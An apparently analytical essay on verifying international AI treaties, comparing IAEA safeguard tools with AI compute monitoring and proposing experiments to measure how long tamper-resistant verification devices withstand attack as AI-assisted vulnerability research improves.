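Nuclear inspectors are the closest precedent for AI treaty verifiers, because they leave seals and cameras in buildings that belong to the state they are checking. The IAEA commissions vulnerability assessments of this equipment, but it has good reason to keep the detailed results from the states it inspects, so researchers can't see them either. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many devices failed on the first attempt, or how long the approved ones withstood attack. A device's long service in nuclear facilities proves little about its security, because tampering may have gone undetected, as it may with a network tap that has run for years without an alarm.

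*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use with AI, based on how technically complex each would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. The assessment can help a government choose which methods to copy first. However, none of the criteria measures resistance to tampering, so a high rating is not evidence that a method would work against a state that tries to defeat it.

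Krawec discusses three of the tools at length and rates them lower the more cooperation they need. She rates an open-source database high. The IAEA's version collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers medium, because it depends on their goodwill, and inventories of data-centre hardware low, because no international body can yet demand them.

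The low rating for inventories has little to do with technology. Other assessments rate counting chips as feasible now, but they measure something different. Nuclear operators list their material, and the IAEA compares the lists with what its inspectors measure. A similar account for chips would need only simple arithmetic. A data centre that starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships out 2,000 and scraps 500 should end it with 52,500. If inspectors count 51,000, the prover must explain 1,500 missing chips. This calculation can't show whether someone has altered the chips that remain.

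The database puts no equipment on the prover's premises, so there is nothing to open or rewire, but a government can censor its own press or plant false stories. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing what states report, what inspectors collect and what comes from other sources. To deceive such a system, a state would have to keep all three consistent. This part of the nuclear experience probably carries over best to AI treaties, because it does not assume that any single device remains secure. It would work less well against a secret training run that used few people and left no public trace.

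### Whether AI shortens the life of a passed test

A team that finds no flaws has tested the device only against the tools it had, and AI is quickly improving those tools. In the Firefox experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a newer AI model had far more success than an older one against the same code, so the difference came from the better tool alone.

That result concerns ordinary software, so it bears only indirectly on treaty devices. Google's 2025 review of TDX is more relevant. According to Intel, Google's team used the AI tools Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM alongside manual review and its own automated tools. The team found five vulnerabilities in a version that Microsoft had already reviewed. Nobody can separate the contribution of AI from that of five months of expert work without knowing which method found which flaw, and Google had already found ten vulnerabilities in the earlier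 version by 2023, before such models existed.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a device has an 85% chance of getting through a year without a new attack that defeats it. If AI lets attackers search for flaws twice as fast, that chance falls to about 0.85², or 72%. If they search ten times as fast, it falls to about 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. These figures assume that undiscovered flaws do not run low and that attackers get better tools while the device stays the same.

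Designers can use the same AI tools before a device goes into service. If an intensive search found nearly all the flaws in a simple network tap, the tap could last longer in service than a device tested without AI. Hardware is at greatest risk if it passed its test before the new tools arrived and nobody can update it. A test report should therefore state which AI models the attackers used, since a device that withstood attacks using 2024 models may not withstand attacks using 2026 models.

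There is even less evidence on how much AI speeds up physical attacks, and no experiment comparable to the Firefox one has measured it. An AI model might suggest where to look for a weakness or help design a circuit board, but someone still has to build the equipment and fit it to a machine. Until there is such an experiment, negotiators have more reason to shorten how long grades stay valid for software and firmware than for seals and enclosures.

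### Experiments that would answer the question

The most direct experiment would be to freeze the design of one prototype, such as a network tap, and have independent teams attack it every year for several years. Each team would receive the full design and spare copies, and the organisers would record the time, money and AI tools each team used. The organisers would also have to publish failed attempts, and could prevent them from going unreported by registering each attempt before it began, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

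Even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt. If three teams attacked the tap for five years without success, a total of 15 team-years, the organisers could say with 95% confidence that such teams succeed less than once in five team-years on average. To support a rate below one in 20, they would need about 60 team-years without a success, which would cost $120 million at $2 million per team-year. The calculation assumes a constant rate of success, so a sudden improvement in tools could invalidate it.

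Two teams working separately can provide an earlier estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in the prototype, the other finds eight, and four of the flaws are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, which leaves about six. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, and the true number remaining will be higher.

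The reviews of TDX cannot provide this estimate, because Intel repaired the known flaws before the next team started. Organisers of a new experiment would have to keep each team's list secret from the other and delay repairs until both teams had finished. Delaying repairs is easier with a prototype than with a product that customers already depend on.

Testing whether a pass predicts resistance to later attacks requires more than one design. Suppose testers attack 40 designs, 20 pass and 20 fail, and the developers repair the flaws found in the 20 that failed. New teams then attack all 40 for three years. If they break five of the designs that passed and 15 of the repaired designs, the first test was a useful guide to resistance. If they break about ten in each group, the first test found flaws worth repairing, but passing it was no sign of greater resistance. A funder could begin with seals,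 which cost far less to buy and attack than AI chips.

None of these experiments would include the secret methods of intelligence agencies. But once a device had gone out of service everywhere, each government could tell a neutral body when its own specialists first defeated it, if they ever did, without revealing how. Comparing those dates with the dates of the first published attacks would show how far the public record lags behind the abilities of the states that a treaty has to restrain. A government might withhold a date or lie about it, but a single date earlier than the first published attack would show that the public record had made the device look more secure than it was.
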